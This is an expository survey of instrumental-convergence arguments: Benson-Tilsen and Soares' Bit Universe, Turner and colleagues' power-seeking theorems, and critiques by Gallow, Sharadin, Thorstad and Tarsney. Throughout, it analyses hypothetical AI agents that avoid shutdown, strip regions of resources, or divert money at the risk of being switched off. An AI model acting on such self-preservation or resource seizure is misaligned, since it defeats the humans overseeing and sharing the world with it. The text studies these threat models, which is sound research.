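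The theorem also covers an agent that cares somewhat about the valley. Suppose the valley's best and worst states differ by 5 in the agent's utility function. The timber is worth 8, so every optimal strategy still takes something from the valley. If the two states differed by 10, the theorem would not apply, and the agent's choice would depend on how much damage the logging did. This resembles the forest example, where a hectare survived only if it was worth more to the agent than the factory that would replace it.

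"At least one action" is a modest conclusion, because collecting a bucket of rainwater in the valley would satisfy it, and the inhabitants might never notice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a stronger result, in which an agent strips a region of its resources. That result requires extra resources to remain useful after the agent has taken the first few, as they do in the paper's own example.

### The Bit Universe

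The Bit Universe is a toy world divided into regions. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight, summed over all regions.

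Take two regions of four cells each. The agent's home region starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The other region, where humans live, starts as 1010. If the agent could not touch the human region, it would have to burn two of its home cells to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2 from the home region. If it burns all four cells in the human region, it can turn every home cell into a 1, for a utility of 4. What it does depends on the weight of the human region:

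| Weight of human region | Human region at the end | Home region at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

At a weight of 0.25, the agent gives the humans' 1s some value but still burns them. At 0.75, it keeps their 1s and uses their 0s as fuel. At 2, it burns most of its home region to fill theirs with 1s. The agent changes the humans' region in all three cases, so they lose if they wanted it to stay as 1010.

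Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this for larger worlds too. If a region has zero weight and the other regions together contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. The agent can leave one cell unburned if it has a spare 0 to burn elsewhere. If the region instead has a positive weight, it ends up with at most one 0, because the agent either burns the 0s or turns them into 1s.

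The humans are at risk because this agent's utility function assigns value only to 1s. If it had assigned a very high value to the human region being in the exact state 1010, and none to any other state of that region, the agent would have left the region alone. The humans are safe only if the agent values the features of the region that they value, and values them enough to outweigh what it could gain by using the region for something else.

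### Which assumptions do the work

The main theorem combines several assumptions about the agent and its world:

1. The agent knows what every strategy would lead to and carries out a best one.
2. Only the final state matters, and its utility is a sum over separate regions.
3. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.
4. The agent can act in every region at every time step.
5. It is indifferent to the region in question, or cares about it less than it stands to gain elsewhere.
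6. Extra resources would let it reach a better result elsewhere.
7. Taking those resources costs less than it yields.

The conclusion rests mainly on the assumptions that the agent does not care about a thing, that the thing is useful to it, and that the agent gives up little by using it. For an agent that always takes the best option, these assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's arguments obvious. The model is still useful, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption fails.

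The assumption that taking resources yields more than it uses is the one most likely to vary between real cases. To support it for the Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter, or roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. They find it implausible that a superintelligent machine could not get a surplus from these sources, since people already do. But these figures measure the total energy present, while the theorem depends on what remains after the agent has built its equipment, moved it into place and dealt with anyone who tries to stop it. Farmers and miners make a surplus, but they rarely have to overcome everyone else who lives on the land. The agent might also trade with the inhabitants, but in this model it would do so only while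 trading brought in more than taking.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that richer resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth, since an agent could use those and the Earth as well. They are answering writers who expect powerful AI systems to leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Their argument relies on the agent being able to act everywhere at once. The chess robot that had to stop playing for 20 hours to get a processor could do only one thing at a time. An agent with a limited number of machines would go to the richest source first and leave a poorer, better-defended one until later. In the model, it would still reach the poorer source eventually, because only the final state counts and delay makes no difference, but it might not if it had a deadline.

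Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects instead that the model's conclusion rests on a premise about how an agent trades off competing values. He grants that an agent willing to sacrifice an inhabited region for gains elsewhere might well cause disaster. But he argues that assuming this willingness adds little to existing debates about such trade-offs, and that the argument then no longer gets its force from instrumental convergence. He also complains that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the designers, who would presumably try to make their systems care about people, and that the agents in them lack moral understanding or motivation. He points out that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

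Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish how likely indifference is. The later power theorems address how many possible goals would lead an agent to take resources, and which goals training produces is an empirical question. A system that can reproduce a moral judgment may still not act on it when a large gain is at stake. Thorstad's objection also doesn't remove a problem that appears in the Bit Universe, where an agent can give a region considerable weight and still rebuild it in a way that its inhabitants would hate.

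The model is least informative about systems with limited abilities. No real system can compare every feasible strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model cannot show when a limited system would start taking resources. They claim only that a sufficiently powerful system that approximates maximisation would very probably strip a region if it could work out how. The model also places the agent outside the universe, where thinking uses no resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often, but consider this makeshift. Their theorems therefore give a reason to expect an agent to take the valley's timber, but no particular reason to think it would turn the valley into computers.

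### Utility as description length

The Bit Universe ends up full of 1s and Xs, which might suggest that optimisers make the world simpler or more uniform. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses information theory to make this idea precise, in a much narrower sense of "simpler" than usual. It shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world, given a suitable code.

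An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely states and longer ones for unlikely states. Morse code does this by giving the common letter "e" a single dot and the rare letter "q" four symbols. If a model M gives state x the probability P(x | M), the ideal description of x has a length of −log₂ P(x | M) bits. For any utility function U over a finite number of states, one can construct a model that makes the states with higher utility more probable:

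P(x | M) = 2^U(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^U(x) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

length of x in bits = log₂ Z − U(x)

Since Z is the same for every state, each additional unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. An action that raises expected utility therefore lowers the expected length by the same amount. M represents the world that the agent is steering towards, as though that world were the likely one, rather than the agent's beliefs.

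Suppose the paperclip agent's workshop can be in four states. With the utilities below, Z is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8:

| State of the workshop | Utility | Probability under M | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the wire is paperclips | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the wire is paperclips | 1 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| The wire is still in coils | 0 | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| The wire has rusted | 0 | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

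If all four states are equally likely, expected utility is 0.75 and the average description is 2.25 bits long. Once the agent has turned all the wire into paperclips, utility is 2 and the description is one bit long.

The post divides the average length into two parts:

average length = H(X) + D(P ‖ M)

H(X) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the state of the world is. D(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the world's actual probabilities P are from those in the model M. johnswentworth describes the agent as making the world more predictable and making it look like M. The workshop shows that these two aims can conflict. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 0, but the divergence rises from 0.25 to 1. The total falls, but the world's probabilities end up further from M's because the agent has put the workshop into M's single most likely state instead of reproducing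 M's mixture of states. The agent's task reduces to matching M as closely as possible only when the entropy is fixed.

This helps in thinking about how much restructuring a goal requires. If only a few states have short descriptions and the world is in some other state, the agent has to change it. If most states satisfy the agent, it may have little to change. One commenter on the post, localdeity, imagines a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent that dislikes a random quarter of them and is equally satisfied with the rest. Specifying a state takes 100 bits at first, and 99.58 bits once the agent has ruled out the states it dislikes. localdeity presented this as a flaw in the result. Wentworth replied that it correctly describes an agent that is easy to satisfy and unlikely to do much harm to other agents.

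Every utility function has its own code, so the result does not predict any particular arrangement. If we swapped the utilities of the finished paperclips and the untouched coils, the coils would get the one-bit description, and an agent with that utility function would minimise description length by guarding the coils and making nothing. The favoured state need not be simple in the ordinary sense either. Another commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, which makes the wall more complicated. Wentworth answered that one can choose a code in which smooth walls have longer descriptions than walls full of holes.

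The length of a description also does not show how many resources an agent would need. In another of localdeity's examples, someone has ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten holes. Filling the top row narrows down the possible positions of the rocks as much as filling the bottom row, but lifting the rocks to the top takes more work. Wentworth replied that accounting for this difference requires including the rest of the world, where the agent could have used the energy for something else. The result itself therefore does not imply that an agent will acquire anything.

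Things can also end up in a small set of states without an agent. *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimisation, describes hypothetical space probes that land all over a cratered planet and roll to the bottoms of the craters. This counts as optimisation by its measure, because the probes end up in far fewer places than someone unaware of the craters would have expected. But the craters neither need nor seek resources.

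The bits in this result measure the length of a description, not the material of the thing described, so "fewer bits" does not support Omohundro's prediction that things will become digital. The workshop with the one-bit description is full of steel. If the paperclip agent replaced the workshop with a simulation, and its utility function gave simulated paperclips no value, the description would get longer.

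## How many goals favour acquisition: the power theorems and their critics

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved what an agent would do if its goal already made the valley's timber worth taking, but not how many goals do so. Writers on instrumental convergence usually say that most do, but there are infinitely many possible goals, so counting them can't show this. The philosopher Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, each is the better choice under infinitely many sets of desires.

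One way to define "most" goals is to draw goals at random and count how often an action is best. Another is to take a single goal, rearrange which outcomes it rewards, and count the arrangements in which the action is best. Both methods treat all outcomes alike, and much of the dispute is about whether that is reasonable for AI systems that people train for a purpose.

### A robot at a fork

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. Such a process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward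 now. An optimal agent follows a policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. This lets them ask what an agent would tend to do because of how its environment is structured, whatever it is rewarded for.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it enters a cupboard and shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall and must then go on to a workshop, a garden or a garage, where it stays forever. Turning left leads to one end state and turning right leads to three.

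Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, given R. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and makes it roughly an average reward per step.

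Let every state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the cupboard, the robot receives the same reward R at every step, so its future total is R × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves R, which is 1/2 on average, so the cupboard's power is 1/2. From the hall, the robot can go to whichever room has the highest reward. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so the hall's power is 3/4. With k rooms it would be k/(k + 1), so each additional room adds less than the one before.

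How often would turning right be optimal? The robot does better on the right when

(1 − γ) × R(hall) + γ × (reward of the best room) > R(cupboard)

A random number between 0 and 1 falls below any given value m with probability m. The chance that turning right is better therefore equals the average of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4:

| Discount rate γ | Share of reward functions for which turning right is optimal |
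|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| close to 1 | nearly 75% |

A robot that considers only its next step has no reason to prefer the hall, because the rooms beyond it are more than one step away. The more weight the robot gives to later steps, the more often it chooses the hall.

These percentages depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only the cupboard, the cupboard would have the highest power of any state. Turner and colleagues point this out, and it is why they needed a definition of "most" that does not rely on one favoured distribution.

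An optimal action can also lead to a state with less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Power is an average, so an extra option that is occasionally very good raises it, but for most reward functions pursuing that option is a detour. Because an optimal agent does not always choose the more powerful position, it is wrong to suspect that the theory is true by definition.

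### Rearranging the rewards

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering all the ways of reassigning its rewards to states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every initial reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

For a very patient robot, only the end states matter. Rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 4 falls on the cupboard in six of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so turning right is optimal in those 18.

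The general proof works by swapping the rewards of the cupboard and the workshop, so it does not need this count. If a reward function makes turning left strictly better, the swap produces one that makes turning right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour the right as favour the left. Because of the garden and the garage, some reward functions favour the right both before and after the swap, so those that favour the right outnumber those that favour the left.

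The argument works because the right-hand side contains a relabelled copy of the left-hand side, with something left over. The main theorem extends this to environments with chance events and cycles. It rests on these conditions:

1. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent follows an optimal policy in it.
2. The agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way don't matter.
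3. The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller set, which one can find by swapping pairs of states.
4. Neither set overlaps with the agent's other long-run options.
5. Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds for every discount rate, but it requires the copy to match step by step. The fork doesn't meet this condition because the cupboard is one step away and the rooms are two steps away.

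The best-known illustration of the power theorems is the video game Pac-Man. At one point, going left kills the player and leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most reward functions over the game's states, a patient optimal player avoids dying immediately, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the game's real scoring system. By the same reasoning, patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when it is a single state they can never leave.

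The theorem's claim about "most" goals can hold even when the preference is weak. If the patient robot receives a reward of 1 in one end state and nothing in the others, turning right is the only good choice in three of the four possible arrangements. If it instead receives 1 in every end state except one, it needs to turn right only when the exception is the cupboard. In the other three arrangements it can do equally well on either side. These ties do not count against the theorem, so the theorem still holds even though the robot usually has no reason to avoid the cupboard.

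The theorem covers only where agents end up, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room may still pass through it. It also doesn't cover acquisition. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

### Agents that make mistakes and agents shaped by training

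Real systems seldom find an optimal policy, and this can change which position is more useful to them. Turner and colleagues remark that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks a winning ticket. In their example, an agent must choose between two junctions. One leads easily to either of two end states. The other leads to three, but two of these require finding one particular action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With random rewards as before, the junction with three end states has the higher power, 3/4 against 2/3. But if the agent will never find the hidden actions, that junction is worth only 1/2 to it, and it does better at the other one.

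Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents a broader result he developed with Prasad Tadepalli. The result covers "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, roughly, those whose choices one can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the goal. Turner considers many useful training processes retargetable.

The fork shows why optimality matters little to this result. Suppose a robot goes to the best end state 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Averaged over all arrangements of the rewards, it turns right three-quarters of the time. So does a robot that always goes to the worst end state. Any rule that depends only on the rewards, and not on which room they are in, will choose the cupboard in a quarter of cases on average. The result does not apply to a robot with a jammed wheel that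 always turns left, because that robot is not retargetable.

Turner also reports a lower bound on the strength of the tendency. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. In the fork, nine rooms instead of three would raise the patient robot's share from 75 to 90 per cent, and 99 rooms would raise it to 99 per cent.

These are still shares of all possible settings, and training selects among them. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) therefore considered only the goals compatible with a system's training, meaning those that would have produced the behaviour its developers rewarded. They argued that an agent that learns one of these goals "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that this result is analytic, not experimental, and assumes the system acquires some goal consistent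 with its training.

Even at the same fork, which goals training leaves open can reverse the robot's likely choice. Suppose training has fixed the patient robot's reward for the workshop at 0.8 and for the garden at 0.3, but never covered the cupboard or the garage, so their rewards could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot then has an 82 per cent chance of turning right. If training had instead fixed the cupboard's reward at 0.9 and left the other three places open, the robot would have a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of turning left.

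### Gallow: randomly chosen desires produce only biases

Gallow tests instrumental convergence with decision theory. He imagines an agent with random desires, meaning that every possible world has the same expected desirability and that learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another. He finds that we cannot predict such an agent's single choice between two actions better than by tossing a coin, even if one action has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble.

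Gallow finds three biases when there are more actions or later choices. They favour actions that leave less to chance, preserving one's desires, and choices that allow more choices later. The last agrees with Turner and colleagues' findings. He finds no bias towards the other convergent means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

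Such a bias can be slight. Suppose the desirability of each possible world follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). One action certainly leads to world A, another certainly leads to world B, and a third leads to world C or world D with equal probability. Averaging C and D makes extreme values less common, so the third action is the best of the three about 30 per cent of the time, against about 35 per cent for each of the other two.

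Gallow disagrees more sharply with Turner and colleagues about survival. He writes that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent making choices that promote its own survival. They disagree partly because their models describe death differently. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, "game over" is a single state. In Gallow's model, an outcome is a complete way the world might be, and a world without the agent could continue in many different ways, some of which the agent might like a great deal.

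In an August 2026 preprint, Clark offers a reply that does not rely on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes the agent achieve less of it, however one weights other possible goals. The dispute then becomes how many of the goals that training produces take time to achieve, and how much an agent would lose by being shut down. Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict behaviour without its size. A similar reply would work for resources only if the goal in question could use them, a condition the argument for acquisition already required.

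The bias towards preserving one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Sharadin: whether acquiring resources promotes a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. He disputes the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that the main accounts in the philosophical literature undermine the premise.

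One family of accounts is probabilistic. Roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. Whether it does depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose a program whose goal is to check one long sum has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding on its own laptop. Seizing a power station might give it a better chance than doing nothing, but probably a worse one than just checking the sum. In the other family that Sharadin considers, the test is whether an action fits the goal, and he argues that this does not help Bostrom either.

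Arguments of this form have a long history, and their conclusions are usually more benign. Sharadin cites John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people would want certain "primary goods" regardless of what else they valued, and used this idea to defend principles of justice. Whether such reasoning leads to a disastrous conclusion therefore depends on what the agents are like and what is useful to them.

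Sharadin's objection bears on Bostrom's argument more than on the theorems. The robot at the fork compares the best result it can get on each side, and that calculation doesn't depend on what "promotes" means. Someone could therefore accept Sharadin's whole argument and still agree that the robot turns right for most reward functions. But the fork example doesn't support the premise he rejects, because turning right falls far short of acquiring extreme amounts of anything.

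### Thorstad: the missing step to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

The informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, meaning ones with goals that people would not want them to have, and that these systems will seek power. Thorstad replies that this definition would include a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that values something else so highly that this harm hardly matters.

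The usual evidence is a set of training failures. In one, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, a system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's top, so it turned the red block on end. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but he thinks none of them is nearly severe enough, and many involve very simple systems.

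Thorstad also doubts that future systems will interpret goals so crudely. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. Turner's dissertation counters this type of reassurance with the argument that a system may know what people want and still not do it, unless its goal leads it to.

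Thorstad first argues that the theorem establishes the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it would not explain why the system was trying. That explanation depends on the conjecture about accumulating resources, which Turner and colleagues do not prove. An interest in keeping options open also does not clearly lead a system to disempower people. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that doing so could remove options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. Power here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to save the whales.

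Thorstad next objects to the counting of states. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. At the fork, suppose the cupboard leads to nine such states. With independent random rewards, the best of the twelve end states is in Dreamland three-quarters of the time, so the patient robot usually turns left. If this is right, Thorstad argues, designers could remove the danger simply by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would regard all nine states as much the same, counting states does not show how it would treat shutdown.

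The second answer is more plausible for most goals that people would give a machine. If all nine dream states always have the same reward, the robot turns left only a quarter of the time, as it did with the original cupboard. But if the goal also makes no distinction between the workshop, the garden and the garage, the odds of it turning left are even. The odds depend on how many differences the goal is sensitive to, and a map of the environment does not contain that information.

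Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that one could swap the values he gives to these outcomes does not show that he might easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, a system with good training data and some capacity for moral learning is not merely lucky if it ends up willing to be shut down.

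Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They write that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem is most informative when nothing is known about a system's goal. Evidence about the system's training should then change the estimate, as it did when training fixed the robot's reward for the cupboard. Thorstad has shown that the count alone cannot support a forecast of catastrophe, but not that training reliably produces goals for which shutdown is acceptable.

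### Tarsney: three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what he calls a grain of truth in the idea. He replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, in which a finite series of choices and chance events leads to a final outcome. The agent can have any utility function over the outcomes, so it does not have to collect rewards step by step.

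He then defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. These conditions express ignorance about the agent's goal, and Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals.

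A position is a convergent instrumental goal in the weak sense if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative. It is convergent in the strict sense if the agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative, and in the absolute sense if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the three conditions.

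Power, on this account, is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Suppose a robot can enter the workshop or the garden, and a free key would also let it into the garage. The key adds new lotteries without removing any. A third of the time, the garage is the robot's favourite and it takes the key. Otherwise the key makes no difference, and the robot chooses at random whether to take it. It therefore takes the key with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, which is convergence in the strict sense but not the absolute sense.

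Now suppose the robot can aim for any of the three rooms but steers badly. It reaches the room it chose 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. A free new motor would change these figures to 80 and 10 per cent. The motor helps no matter which room the robot likes best. If the rooms have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the motor raises expected utility from 0.7 to 0.85. Any agent that prefers some rooms to others will take it, so this is convergence in the absolute sense.

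Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes much as Turner and colleagues do. His positive results are:

| What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| More than the weaker one in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of what the weaker one offers, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
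| More than a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but replies that they also imply that an agent that would gain from a more powerful position will give something up, or accept some risk of a bad outcome, to reach it. Every random agent will accept at least a small risk for a position that is better in every direction.

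Tarsney also proves that these comparisons can never cover every case. Take four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate whichever outcome it likes least and receive one of the other three at random. In another, it can raise the chance of its favourite outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Their value depends on whether the agent is easy to please:

| Agent | Can eliminate one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
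|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If we know nothing about which outcomes an agent prefers, we can't always tell which of two positions it is more likely to choose. No definition of power can therefore rank every pair of positions and also predict the agent's more likely choice each time.

The predictions improve as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent's utility function. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, is almost as good. Suppose near-absolute power has a utility close to 1, a failed attempt to get it has a utility of 0, and the agent can expect at most 0.6 without trying. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success exceeds about 60 per cent. If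 the agent can already expect 0.98, the chance must exceed about 98 per cent. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be of little use for predicting how AI systems would behave in a world of many strong competitors, where nobody can get near absolute power and trying is dangerous.

Tarsney also considers agents that object to seeking power for its own sake, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks. If such aversions are possible, no goal is convergent in the absolute sense. But someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney suspects that the weaker forms of convergence would still hold. He observes that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The actual chance depends on how people build the agent, which he deliberately leaves out of his framework.

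### From power to energy, matter and money

An agent's power depends on what it can do from its present position. A full battery therefore adds nothing to the power of a robot that has shut down for good, though it still holds the same amount of energy. Power can also grow without more energy or matter. Tarsney points out that free information often expands the range of lotteries open to an agent and never shrinks it, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned.

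One agent's power need not reduce anyone else's either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any topping one of them suggests, so each friend has absolute power over the pizza. By contrast, once a machine has burned a litre of fuel, nobody else can use that fuel. A result showing that agents seek power therefore does not show that they take things from people, unless the agents and the people have conflicting goals or need the same supplies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand when a power-seeking agent would tend to disempower others.

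A result about power carries over to a resource if holding the resource leaves the agent able to do everything it could do before and makes the agent more effective at whatever it might aim for. Money, energy and computing power can come close to this, and Tarsney suggests that they may then resemble the better motor. He calls the connection tenuous because it requires a good deal of idealisation. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so his strongest results seldom apply exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build the link between power and resources into their regional model by defining a resource as anything that makes actions possible and by letting the agent leave any surplus unused.

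The match is poorer when an agent can get a resource at any time. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. Suppose a robot can buy a battery in one step and sell it in the next. At a discount rate γ of 0.99, owning the battery changes the robot's power by no more than 0.01. A patient agent with a dependable supplier therefore gains little power by hoarding. If the supplier might close, or someone else might buy the last battery, the move is no longer reversible, and having the battery early can make a large difference.

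## What limits acquisition: bounded goals, costs, discounting and trade

When resources bring diminishing returns, an agent may reach a point where acquiring more is not worth the effort and risk. How soon it does also depends on what its goal includes, how much it cares about the distant future, and who else wants the same resources.

### Goals that an agent can nearly finish

A paperclip maximiser can always increase its utility by making another paperclip. Suppose instead that an agent's utility is 1 if a certain box contains 1,000 paperclips on Friday, and 0 if it doesn't. This goal is bounded because the agent's expected utility equals its probability of success, which can't exceed 1.

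A bounded goal, such as having a thousand paperclips in a box, still gives an agent a reason to take precautions. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of success, it could use more resources to recount the paperclips, guard the box or keep a spare thousand in another building. If these precautions raise the probability of success to 99.9 per cent and have no downside, an expected-utility maximiser will take them. It would then have a reason to aim for 99.99 per cent, and so on, because it can never be completely certain.

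But acquiring resources usually has a downside. Suppose there is a probability q that the attempt ruins everything, perhaps because the agent's owners catch it diverting money and switch it off. The attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × 0.999 > 0.99

which requires q to be below about 0.9 per cent. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

| Chance of success now | Chance with more resources | Highest risk of ruin worth taking |
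|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.90% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.090% |

The closer the agent is to being certain of success, the less risk it will accept. Seizing a power station would almost certainly carry a risk above 0.9 per cent for any system that people can still switch off, so a bounded goal strongly discourages taking things that people would fight to keep. It does little to prevent acquisition that nobody would notice or mind, such as saving a backup file. The deterrent also weakens as the agent becomes more capable, since a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing to seize the power station would gain by trying.

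The calculation also assumes that the agent is already likely to succeed. If its owners planned to switch it off, and this cut its chance of success to 50 per cent, it would accept a risk of ruin of almost 50 per cent in an attempt to raise that chance to 99.9 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that powerful systems would have only bounded goals. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he suggests that training might produce a utility function with a hundred parts, and that more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. He thinks a function that covers everything the agent knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort.

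A small unbounded piece of a goal can have a large effect. Suppose an agent is sure of its box of paperclips, worth 1, but each planet it acquires adds another 0.01. It would risk losing everything for one planet only if the chance of loss was below about 1 per cent. For a hundred planets, it would accept a chance of up to 50 per cent. The bounded part of the goal deters the agent from taking large risks only while the possible gains are small. Yudkowsky's claim that a goal would probably contain such an unbounded piece is a conjecture about which functions are simple, and he offers no measurements of what training produces.

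Some people hope to avoid the problem by building a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky replies that building a powerful maximiser to do the work would also be good enough, and might be the laziest option. Satisficing therefore doesn't rule out a disaster, but a satisficer could also do the job well enough on the laptop it already has. Which option it takes depends on the order in which it considers them.

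Yudkowsky also argues that developers will keep training AI systems to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more money. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even if most systems sought few resources, some would seek more.

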